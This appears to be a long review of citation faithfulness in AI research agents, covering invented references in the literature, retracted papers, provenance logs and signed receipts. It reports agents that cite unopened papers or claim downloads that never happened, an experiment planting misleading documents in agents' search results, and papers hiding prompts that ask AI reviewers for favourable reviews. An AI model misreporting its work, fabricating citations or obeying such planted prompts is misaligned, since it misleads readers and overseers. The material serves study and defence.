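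To test how well models search without help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers put the drop at roughly 25 to 40 points, although the scores they list give drops of 14 to 36. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in general.

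These experiments measured answers, not citations, but the same habit would affect a literature search. If a model's first guess is that brisk walking lowers blood pressure, it may search for those words and will mostly find papers that support the guess. A question about a paper published last month better tests whether the model can learn from a source, because it can't have learned the result in training.

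### Whether it matters if the paper supports the claim

If a model didn't use the trial it cites, but the trial does show what the model claims, one could argue that nothing has gone wrong. The reader can check the claim against the trial, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the trial was done, not on how the model came to cite it. Researchers do something similar when they remember a result and look up a reference for it. The model may also have learned the fact from the cited paper during training.

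This argument is convincing for a single fact that is easy to check, such as the year of a film. It is much weaker when the evidence is mixed, because a citation chosen to agree with a claim isn't independent evidence for it. Suppose ten trials have tested brisk walking, and either eight or two of them found a benefit. A model that opens one trial at random and reports the result will cite a positive trial 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. A reader who sees it cite a positive trial learns something, because that is four times as likely if eight trials were positive. A model that starts from the claim that walking works and searches until it finds support will cite a positive trial in both cases, so its citation shows only that at least one positive trial exists.

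The model may also have missed text that would have changed the claim. For example, the report of a cited trial might mention a larger trial that found no effect. A reader who checks only the cited sentence would miss this too. Singha Roy and colleagues found that claims matched the evidence far better when models had the full documents and an instruction to weigh them.

Unfaithful citations also hide the errors that matter most. Whether the model used the paper makes little difference unless its memory is wrong or out of date. In that case, a model that relies on the paper can correct itself, while one that only adds it as a reference may attach it to the old claim. In the Seljuk example, the model cited two passages that gave a different date.

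### How many people read what they cite

Human authors also cite papers they haven't read. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate how often this happens by studying misprints in citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. Of its roughly 4,300 citations, 196 had an error in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different errors, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

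People who make their own mistakes should rarely make the same one, so most of the repeats probably came from copying someone else's reference list. If we assume that the first author to make each error had consulted the original, and that everyone who repeated it had not, the share of readers is the number of distinct misprints (D) divided by the total (T):

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 23%

The assumption about the first authors is doubtful, since someone can also make a new error while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modelled how errors spread. In the model, each new author finds the paper in an existing reference list, then either consults the original or copies the reference, and has a small chance of adding a new misprint either way. With N as the total number of citations, this gives

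R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,105/4,256) ≈ 22%

Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it. Their later *Theory of citing* (2011) analyzed twelve famous papers and gave estimates ranging from 11% to 58% for individual papers. It concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

The most serious objection is that copying a reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a researcher can read a paper and, on another day, copy its reference from somewhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove otherwise, but reply that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error.

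Other objections concern the data:

- **The database may have created some of the repeats.** Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index that the study used, explained in a 2007 discussion of *A mathematical theory of citing* that the index groups variants of a reference under one heading, which can make different references look identical. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprints against the original articles and found that 16 of the references had been correct.
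- **Some authors repeated their own errors.** Adjusting for this raises the first estimate from 23% to 29%.
- **Some misprints are more likely than others.** The 2002 paper claims that there are 10,000 ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number. There are 36, because each of the four digits has nine wrong values. The 2011 version assumes about fifty likely misprints, which would lead us to expect about 4 chance occurrences of any one of them, still far fewer than 78.

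There is strong evidence that authors often copy citations, but only weak evidence for what share of them read the papers they cite. One physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share at 50%, according to the US Office of Research Integrity's newsletter (ORI, 2003). Famous papers are also a special case, since authors can cite them without looking them up. Simkin and Roychowdhury's own model gives an average share of about 33% for papers in one large physics journal.

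Copied content is stronger evidence of an unread source than a copied page number is. *Theory of citing* describes a book passage that two authors had misquoted in three places. Of seven later papers that cited those authors and quoted the passage, six repeated all three errors, so their writers had almost certainly not checked the book.

The 20% can't be compared with the 2% to 19% of cited pages that Sonnet 5 and Luna opened, because Simkin and Roychowdhury counted anyone who took the reference from the original or another trusted source as a reader. By that standard, a model that copies its references from DBLP through a protocol server would count as having read every paper, even though it received only metadata. It would also leave no misprints to reveal that it had copied them.

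## Errors already in the literature that servers return

A model can get bad evidence even when a server finds the right paper, returns its full text and labels it correctly, because the paper itself may be unreliable. It may cite works that don't exist, the journal may have retracted it, or somebody may have written it to mislead.

Suppose half of the participants in the brisk walking trial were invented, and the journal has since retracted the article. The DOI still works, and the abstract still reports a fall in blood pressure. A model could read the whole article, base its answer on the trial and cite it accurately, but the answer would have no sound evidence behind it.

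### How an invented reference can return as a search result

Models can add errors to the literature, and other models may later find them there. An invented reference would pass from one model to another this way in six steps. The evidence is much better for the first steps than for the last.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model invents a reference | Strong: many controlled tests |
| An author leaves it in a manuscript | Strong for the overall trend, plus a few admissions |
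| It gets through screening and peer review | Strong: several audits of published papers |
| A catalogue creates an entry for it | Good for Google Scholar, thin for other catalogues |
| Other authors cite it | Individual cases, some older than language models |
| Another model's search returns it | Plausible, but the audits below didn't test it |

Authors rarely admit to submitting papers with references invented by AI. One who did told Retraction Watch, which reports on retractions and research misconduct, that she had used AI tools while drafting a paper. She kept her real sources in a reference manager, but each time the AI refined the draft, it added invented ones. She deleted some and kept others to check later, then submitted a version that still contained invented references. Neither the reviewers nor the journal noticed before publication.

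### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many invented references reach the literature. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated between 2020 and 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN and a 10% sample of PMC. The researchers then looked for each cited title in three steps:

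1. They searched a combined copy of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini set aside references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources. It also extracted titles again where software had garbled them, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

A title can fail all three steps and still belong to a real work, perhaps one in an obscure journal. The researchers therefore used the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline, and counted only the excess over it as invented. The unmatched share was fairly stable until the release and rose most steeply from mid-2024. This method estimates the rate of invented references in a whole collection, but can't show whether any particular reference is fake.

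| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references across the four collections. Zhao and colleagues call this conservative, and the matching rules support that description. The audit checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as real. It also tolerates small differences in wording and leaves out references without a title, which make up 18.2% of the total. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that the audit also accepts any title that appears in at least three Google Scholar records, so an invented reference that three papers repeat would pass as real.

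The researchers estimated the yearly total less cautiously than they matched references. Their data end in August, so they projected the remaining months by assuming exponential growth. The PMC number also seems to be scaled up from the 10% sample, because 0.27% of the sample's references in an average month would be only about 800. As a check, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged nonexistent was broadly in line with the estimates.

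Most affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A model therefore can't avoid the problem by skipping a few obviously bad papers. The journal's standing is also only a limited guide. In PMC, the most cited journals had the lowest rates and the least cited had the highest, with no clear trend in between.

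Screening removes only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't normally check reference lists. They also checked the published versions in PMC of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Topaz and colleagues, the group that tested 26 models on missing references. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PMC's open-access collection from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers had 125.6 million references, and Topaz and colleagues checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

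For each citation, a program fetched the record that the identifier led to and compared the two. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the mismatches went through filters designed to remove false positives, and the program then searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A citation counted as fabricated if its title was in none of the four, and as a reference error if the paper was real but the identifier was wrong.

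The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (fourth quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Review articles, which both people and models use to find other studies, had a rate 57% higher than that of other papers. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated and named real urologists as authors.

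Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the system's precision was 91% in a check of 500 records. At that rate, around 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged as fabricated may be real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, objected that the letter gives too little detail about the method. The researchers also didn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

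The Lancet audit probably missed most invented references. PMC papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies well over 1,000 invented references per 10,000 papers, while the audit found about 50 per 10,000 in late 2025. The most likely reason is that a nonexistent paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so an invented reference gets into the audit only if a model, an author or a publisher's software has attached another paper's identifier to it. The audit is still good evidence that the rate is rising steeply.

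Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works. Catalogues and servers therefore had no correction or retraction to show for those papers.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue that any paper with an invented reference should be retracted. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when one or two such references are incidental to the findings. That could describe many of the affected papers, since 91% had no more than two. The audit recommends that indexes add a warning to affected records, which a server could then return with the paper.

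### Why authors and reviewers miss them

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. More than half of the flagged citations (1,301) were valid, and another 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of them, and the other 136 had serious errors in the record.

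These 739 citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The yearly share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of the earlier years were before ChatGPT, so many of the invalid citations can't have come from language models.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) found a sharper change at four high-performance computing conferences. They found no citations in the 2021 proceedings whose titles were missing from the cited location, but found 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it to generate citations.

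Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 valid responses.

| Behaviour | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI users who cite papers an AI tool suggested without reading them | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 10–27% |
| Reviewers who don't check references thoroughly | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | 59–88% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are wide because the samples are small. They are also reliable only if the respondents were typical, which is doubtful because the researchers recruited them through social media and emails to conference authors and reviewers. People may be reluctant to admit to citing papers they haven't read, so the first figure could be too low. Even so, 24 of the 30 reviewers said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission, which is consistent with how many fake references get through review.

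### Catalogue entries for papers that don't exist

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. These entries are useful for old books and articles that aren't online, but an invented reference can get one too. Information Matters points out that a researcher who searches for the title may take this entry as confirmation that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024 among the references they couldn't match to a real publication.

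Some of these entries have themselves been cited. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses one with 43 citations in Google Scholar. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) summarises how the education researcher Ben Williamson followed citations of an article attributed to him that he never wrote. According to the University of Eastern Finland, other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references from the Lancet audit, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

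People have also cited nonexistent papers without using language models. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traced one such article, which had nearly 400 citations. Kroonenberg had noticed the reference in an Elsevier journal's guidelines for authors.

A catalogue can also introduce errors. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited AugMix, a real study of image recognition, under the same wrong title. They traced the title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. A protocol server that exports OpenReview's record unchanged would reproduce the mistake.

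Invented authors can enter databases the same way invented papers do. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any author with a publication record. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report described a 2025 materials science article with at least nine apparently invented references, credited to names such as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The article's Crossref record lists these references with DOIs that don't work. A server that requests the article's reference list from Crossref would pass these references to the model, though looking up each DOI would expose them.

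That check fails if somebody writes the missing paper. One of the nonexistent conference papers that Bienz and colleagues found turned up on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can create a profile and upload documents. It had bullet points instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. A model searching the web for this reference could find a matching title and a full text.

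There is less evidence for the last step, in which a scholarly search returns an invented paper to another model. Tay checked 100 references from academic search tools and concluded that such tools almost never give false references, because they retrieve records and use code to verify them. The remaining problems were small errors inherited from the source index and real papers that didn't support the claims they were cited for. A server for PubMed or DBLP is probably safer than a general web search, since neither catalogue creates an entry for a work merely because another paper cites it.

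Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn invented references from the papers in their training data. The worry is reasonable, but their audit doesn't measure whether this happens.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and often adds "RETRACTED" to the title. Publishers can register the retraction with Crossref, and Retraction Watch keeps its own database of retractions. A catalogue that uses these sources can mark the paper as retracted in its record.

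MCP doesn't require servers to pass the retraction mark on to the model. A server that returns only the title, authors and abstract can omit it. The server may also fetch a repository copy that predates the retraction, so the model could read the whole paper without seeing the notice.

Models can't make up for this from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. These were well-known cases from before October 2023, so the models had a good chance of having seen them reported in training. The models could not search the web.

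| Model | Retractions recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

Models often gave the wrong reason for the retractions they recognised. When they missed a retraction, they often answered that the text didn't mention one, which suggests that they had checked the text for a notice instead of relying on memory. Of their clear answers about valid articles, only about 0.1% wrongly called the article retracted.

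The same study includes a small, unintended test of labelling retracted papers in their titles. Three articles in the comparison set had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and models given the full text recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but a server can add a label with almost no effort. It makes sense to put the label in the title, where it is harder to overlook than in a separate field.

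*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites two tests from 2025 that asked models to use retracted papers rather than identify them. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or under serious doubt, and none of its 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or doubts. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers.

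*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for AI systems that write about research:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer can be scored by the fraction of its supporting citations that are either to unretracted papers or carry a retraction warning. If one of 20 supporting citations is to a retracted paper without a warning, the answer scores 0.95. The score excludes citations that discuss the retraction, since a history of scientific fraud has to cite fraudulent papers. A program can calculate much of the score from Crossref and Retraction Watch data. A high score isn't very reassuring, though, because most papers are never retracted, so even a careless system will score well on ordinary questions. The one retracted paper may also be the one the whole answer depends on.

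### Sources written to mislead

Some documents are deliberately misleading. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how research agents respond to them. For each of 100 research tasks, their system, MisKnow-Agent, produced realistic documents that supported a false conclusion. The researchers added these documents to the agents' private search results without publishing them online. They then counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or rejected it.

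The main tests used two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models.

| Misleading documents | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 54.7% |
| Three | 61.0% |
| Five | 58.3% |

A single document caused most of the harm, and its position in the search results mattered less than its format. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers, as text from a literature server always does, compared with 37.5% when they looked like social media posts.

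The rate was 85.5% when the agents received the documents just before they wrote the final report, about twice the rate when they received them earlier. An agent that still has research to do may find better evidence that displaces the false claim. Google's Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable, with rates of 27% after one document and 54% after three.

These percentages don't measure how often agents are misled in ordinary use, because agents in the experiment were guaranteed access to the documents. Some of the false conclusions were also about studies or events that never happened, so an agent might have found no source contradicting them.

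Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. The five included the three models that ran the agents, so a model can recognise a document as misleading when asked to check it and still rely on it when writing a report. The researchers tried two defences with DeerFlow that build on this ability.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, across three models |
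|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| An instruction to verify evidence before relying on it | 37–57% |
| A second agent that checks the finished report claim by claim | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models, but for the third it worked worse than either one alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them as confirmation. A check against a separate source, such as a different catalogue, might work better, though the study didn't test this.

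A document can also contain instructions to the model. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that published papers have included prompts asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. A model that fetches such a paper for a literature search receives the prompt with the rest of the text. Zhu and colleagues excluded such instructions, so their results reflect only the effect of false content. A host can limit the harm by requiring the user's approval before the model does anything beyond searching and reading.

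The server itself may be insecure. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414. It found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, and 91.8% of the tested servers didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control who has access. A server that only searches public papers may reasonably do without OAuth. But if an intruder can change what a server returns, a model could receive false text under a real DOI, and the citation would look correct. The study covered servers of all kinds, so it doesn't show how common these weaknesses are in servers for scientific papers. Users can reduce the risk by choosing servers run by the catalogue or publisher, and by comparing important passages with a copy from another source.

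## Recording what was read and checking citations against it

Readers can check from the finished answer whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim it is cited for. To find out whether the model opened the paper, they need provenance, a record of the steps that produced a claim and the source, version and passage it came from. This record has to be kept while the model is working.

### A record for one claim

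Suppose a model writes that brisk walking lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 points in adults over 65, and cites the trial. A full record for that sentence, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | 10.5555/walk.65 | Server, from the catalogue it queried |
| Version | Accepted manuscript | Server |
| Address fetched | The PDF's location in a repository | Server, which made the request |
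| Time | 5 December 2026, 10:14 UTC | Server and host, separately |
| Content hash | 9f2c… | Server for the file, host for the text the model received |
| Passage | Characters 18,204 to 18,317, with the quoted words | Model proposes it, host confirms it |
| Reading depth | Full text | Server for what it sent, host for what reached the model |
| Retraction status | None registered on that date | Server, from Crossref or Retraction Watch |
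| Tool call | Call 14, `extract_sections` | Host and server |

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a file or text. Changing one character produces a different code, so two people can confirm they have the same text without sending it to each other. The record needs one hash for the file and another for the extracted text, because two programs can extract different text from the same PDF.

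The host can record more reliably than the server how much of a paper the model read, and which passages, because the host may shorten what the server sends and only the host has both the source text and the finished answer.

The model's own account is the weakest evidence for any of these fields. A model writes "I read the full paper" by producing likely text, as it writes everything else. In tests by Guo and colleagues, some agents reported downloads that never happened. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, asked models to label each claim with the tool result behind it. These labels can be wrong, and models sometimes leave them out. About 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models.

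Hosts and servers record events as they happen, but they aren't neutral. Siddique (2026) points out in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a log is only as trustworthy as the party that kept it. Even a server's name is weak evidence, because servers report their own names and versions and the protocol doesn't verify them (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026).

### Comparing citations with fetches

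The simplest audit needs only the answer and the host's log.

1. List the works that the answer cites, and convert each reference to a DOI if it has one.
2. List the works for which a tool call returned an abstract, passages or full text, and convert them the same way.
3. Report every work on the first list that is missing from the second.

Suppose an answer about walking cites ten papers, and the model has supplied a quotation for each paper it opened.

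| Paper | Cited for | Text that reached the model | Quotation in that text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower blood pressure | Full text | Yes |
| 2 | An effect within 12 weeks | Full text | Yes |
| 3 | The effect of walking speed | Full text | No |
| 4 | The effect in people on medication | Selected passages | Yes |
| 5 | Lower blood pressure | Abstract | Yes |
| 6 | Few injuries | Abstract | Yes |
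| 7 | Walking habits a year later | Abstract | No |
| 8 | Lower heart rate | Title only | No quotation |
| 9 | Better sleep | Title only | No quotation |
| 10 | Fewer falls | Nothing | No quotation |

The audit lists papers 8 and 9, which appeared only in search results, and paper 10, which the model probably cited from memory.

The reading-depth check adds a warning for papers 5, 6 and 7. An abstract is enough for the main result of paper 5, but abstracts often leave out injuries. Passage matching then rejects papers 3 and 7 because their quotations aren't in the text the model received. Paper 6 passes because its quotation is real, but the quoted sentence is about blood pressure and doesn't mention injuries. Someone has to compare the sentence with the claim to notice this. Four of the ten citations, to papers 1, 2, 4 and 5, would remain after all the checks if their quotations support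 the claims.

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cited paper is in the log | A tool returned some of its text | How much |
| Reading depth | How much text reached the model | Whether the claim comes from that text |
| Passage match | The quoted words are in that text | Whether they support the claim |
| Support | The passage supports the claim, according to the judge | Whether the model relied on it |

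None of these checks shows that the answer depended on the paper. Testing that requires an experiment such as the one by Abbas and colleagues, who changed a number in the source and asked the question again. If a log includes timestamps and the model's drafts, a reviewer can at least use it to identify a paper that the model fetched only after writing the sentence that cites it.

The audit can also raise false alarms. The model may have read paper 10 as a preprint with a different DOI, or the user may have pasted it into the conversation. A hyphen at the end of a line in the PDF could make the quotation from paper 3 look invented. The program should therefore link known versions of a paper and ignore differences in spacing and hyphens.

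A host can also prevent some of these citations. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), GPT-5.4 cited sources by handles, which are labels that stand for documents, and the researchers archived every request and response. If a host accepts only handles that it has issued, the model can't cite a document that no tool returned. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's Deep Research may have invented fewer links than Google's agent because it was similarly restricted to citing pages it had visited, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the system.

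### Tests of logs and receipts

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used logs to check three open-source research systems. In each system, several agents search, take notes and pass them to an orchestrator agent, which assembles the final report. The researchers listed every web address the system had retrieved and discarded citations to any other address. They also took the source text from the log instead of downloading the pages again, which avoided paywalls and pages that had since changed.

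A judging model, GPT-5 mini, then looked for claims without a supporting citation. For each one, the program traced the error from the final report back through the agents' notes to where it began.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported claims rather than citation mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
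| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

A system can therefore keep a correct log of the pages it retrieved and still produce very poor citations. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the source document, so readers couldn't follow the citation to its source.

Agents introduced most errors when they combined several documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of excerpts from single documents had a mistake, compared with 70.8% of sentences in the notes a researcher agent wrote from them. A provenance record should therefore stay attached to the original passage through every step.

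Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator the original excerpts raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling it not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors were around four points, so these gains could be due to chance. The judge's labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

A log and a citation can both be valid and still belong to different answers. Someone could attach the log of a careful answer about walking to a careless one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested a receipt that prevents this by computing one hash from the claim, its passage, the source version and the steps that led to the answer. If anyone replaces one part, the hash no longer matches.

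| What the checker had | Claims moved from another answer that it caught |
|---|---|
| A citation and a separate log | 18.0% |
| The same, with a shared run number | 22.7% |
| The combined receipt | 99.2% |

The receipt caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions across all kinds and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid records. Verification took about half a millisecond. The design assumes that the program keeping the log records events accurately, so it doesn't protect against a host that records false ones.

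The same study shows that an intact receipt is little evidence that the cited passage supports the claim. One of the study's optional support checks, which required a passage to contain at least half of the claim's words, accepted all 16 misleading claims that the researchers wrote to fool it. For example, it would accept "Walking did not lower blood pressure" against a passage that reports the opposite. A stricter check, tested on 384 labelled pairs, still had a false acceptance rate of 7.3%, which rose to 9.4% for previously unseen kinds of error.

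Basu tested receipts that the program running the tools signs with a secret key. The model never has the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. The benchmark had 1,800 invented exchanges, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
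| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |

The checks added less than 15 milliseconds per response. When an outside agent did the work and left no receipts, the system fetched the cited addresses again and caught 78.4% of the invented ones. Because Basu planted the errors in otherwise correct responses, real errors may be harder to catch. The number of results isn't among a receipt's signed fields, although Basu writes that the signature protects it. A checker would have to recount the results from the stored output, whose hash is signed.

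### Checking the passage itself

Several recent systems check claims against the cited paper, but they differ in how much of it they read. *RefVerifier* (2026) gives a model the full text and asks it to find the supporting passage and return a verdict. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does something similar with the PDF, tells the model to use nothing else, and then makes a second pass for statements that look suspicious. *ScientistOne* (2026) compares claims with the abstract only, so it could reject a correct claim about a paper's methods. The judging agent in *CiteAudit* (2026) instead decides whether the cited paper exists.

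The choice of checker also changes the measured error rate. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) therefore proposes calibrating the checker on citations that people have labelled. The user chooses what share of unsupported citations the system may miss, say 10%, and the method sets the checker's threshold to flag at least 90% of them. The guarantee holds only if new citations resemble the labelled ones. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor checker can meet the target by flagging nearly everything.

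### What current standards and tools can record

W3C PROV, a general provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes entities, activities and agents. In the walking example, the PDF and the answer are entities, the download is an activity and the server is an agent. PROV could express most of the record above. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), it shows how a system produced an output but doesn't link each claim to its evidence.

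MCP has no standard field for a DOI, a content hash or reading depth, but servers can put them in several places. The current MCP specification lets a tool return any JSON data in the `structuredContent` field, and a server can declare in advance which fields that data will contain. A tool can also return a document with the date it was last modified. Another field, `_meta`, holds custom metadata and can carry codes that let developers follow one request across several systems.

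The `resultType` field, included in each result since July 2026, could mislead people. The value "complete" means that the request finished, so a server will label a result "complete" even when it returns only an abstract.

The fields a tool declares don't always reach the client. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, which examined the code of 22 servers, describes tools whose developers had defined an output format that another software layer then removed. MCP is also phasing out its logging feature. According to the AI Alliance, developers should instead use OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, or a program's ordinary error output.

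No standard for citation records seems close. Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, the newest from October 2026, includes none for recording sources. Proposal 2787, for signed records of tool calls, isn't on the list. A prototype in vaaraio's *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)* (2026) groups the fields of each record by who vouches for them, and citation records should do the same.

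Other projects already sign records, but mostly of the call and not of the text it returned:

- cMCP, the open-source project that Siddique describes, checks each call inside a protected area of the processor and signs a record of which tools ran. It doesn't yet cover the tool server's response.
- Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for recording whether a program was allowed to use a tool. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard.
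- *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt, instead of the agent or its operator.

The last approach would suit scientific papers best. If PubMed's server signed a hash of each text it sent, a reader wouldn't have to trust the AI company's log to know what the server had supplied.

The main AI interfaces offer simpler links between sentences and sources. In January 2025, Anthropic introduced a citations feature for developers that returns the quoted text and its position in the supplied document. The feature takes the quotation from the document itself, so the passage is matched automatically. In 2025, the search features in OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces marked which part of the answer a link belonged to, so readers knew which page to open but not where to look on it.

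Some servers check references. Anthropic's directory page *Scholar Sidekick* (2026) describes a server that looks up retractions, finds open copies and compares a cited title with the record at its DOI. The server also adds a provenance block to each formatted reference, which records the program that formatted it and the style used. A reference can pass all of these checks even if the model never opened the paper.

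Marketing can use "provenance" even more loosely. Digital Science's *Show your sources* promises answers "with full provenance" from its Dimensions server without defining the term. The transcript tool that Rose and colleagues built is more useful, but the model has to supply the parts of the conversation that the server didn't see, so the host's log would be stronger evidence.

### A proposed standard for research agents

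In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research. It requires that an independent reviewer can verify a claim using only the answer, the cited sources and a provenance graph, with far less effort than it took to produce the claim. The graph connects sources to reasoning steps, and those steps to claims. Its links show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another.

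The standard has four measures:

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims
- Provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the answer reports / all such conflicts
- Audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

Provenance soundness is essentially citation precision, except that a program scores support from 0 to 1 and a threshold determines what passes. Contradiction transparency is the most original measure, and it addresses a weakness of citation checks. An answer that cites three positive walking trials and omits a negative one it also retrieved can have perfect citation precision, but it would score zero for transparency if that were the only conflict. The measure is hard to calculate because somebody first has to find every conflict among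 the sources.

Rasheed and colleagues haven't tested the standard on a working agent. They give one constructed example with four sources and three claims about whether retrieval improves accuracy. An opaque system scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while the proposed design scores 1 on all three. These numbers illustrate the formulas but don't show that real agents would improve.

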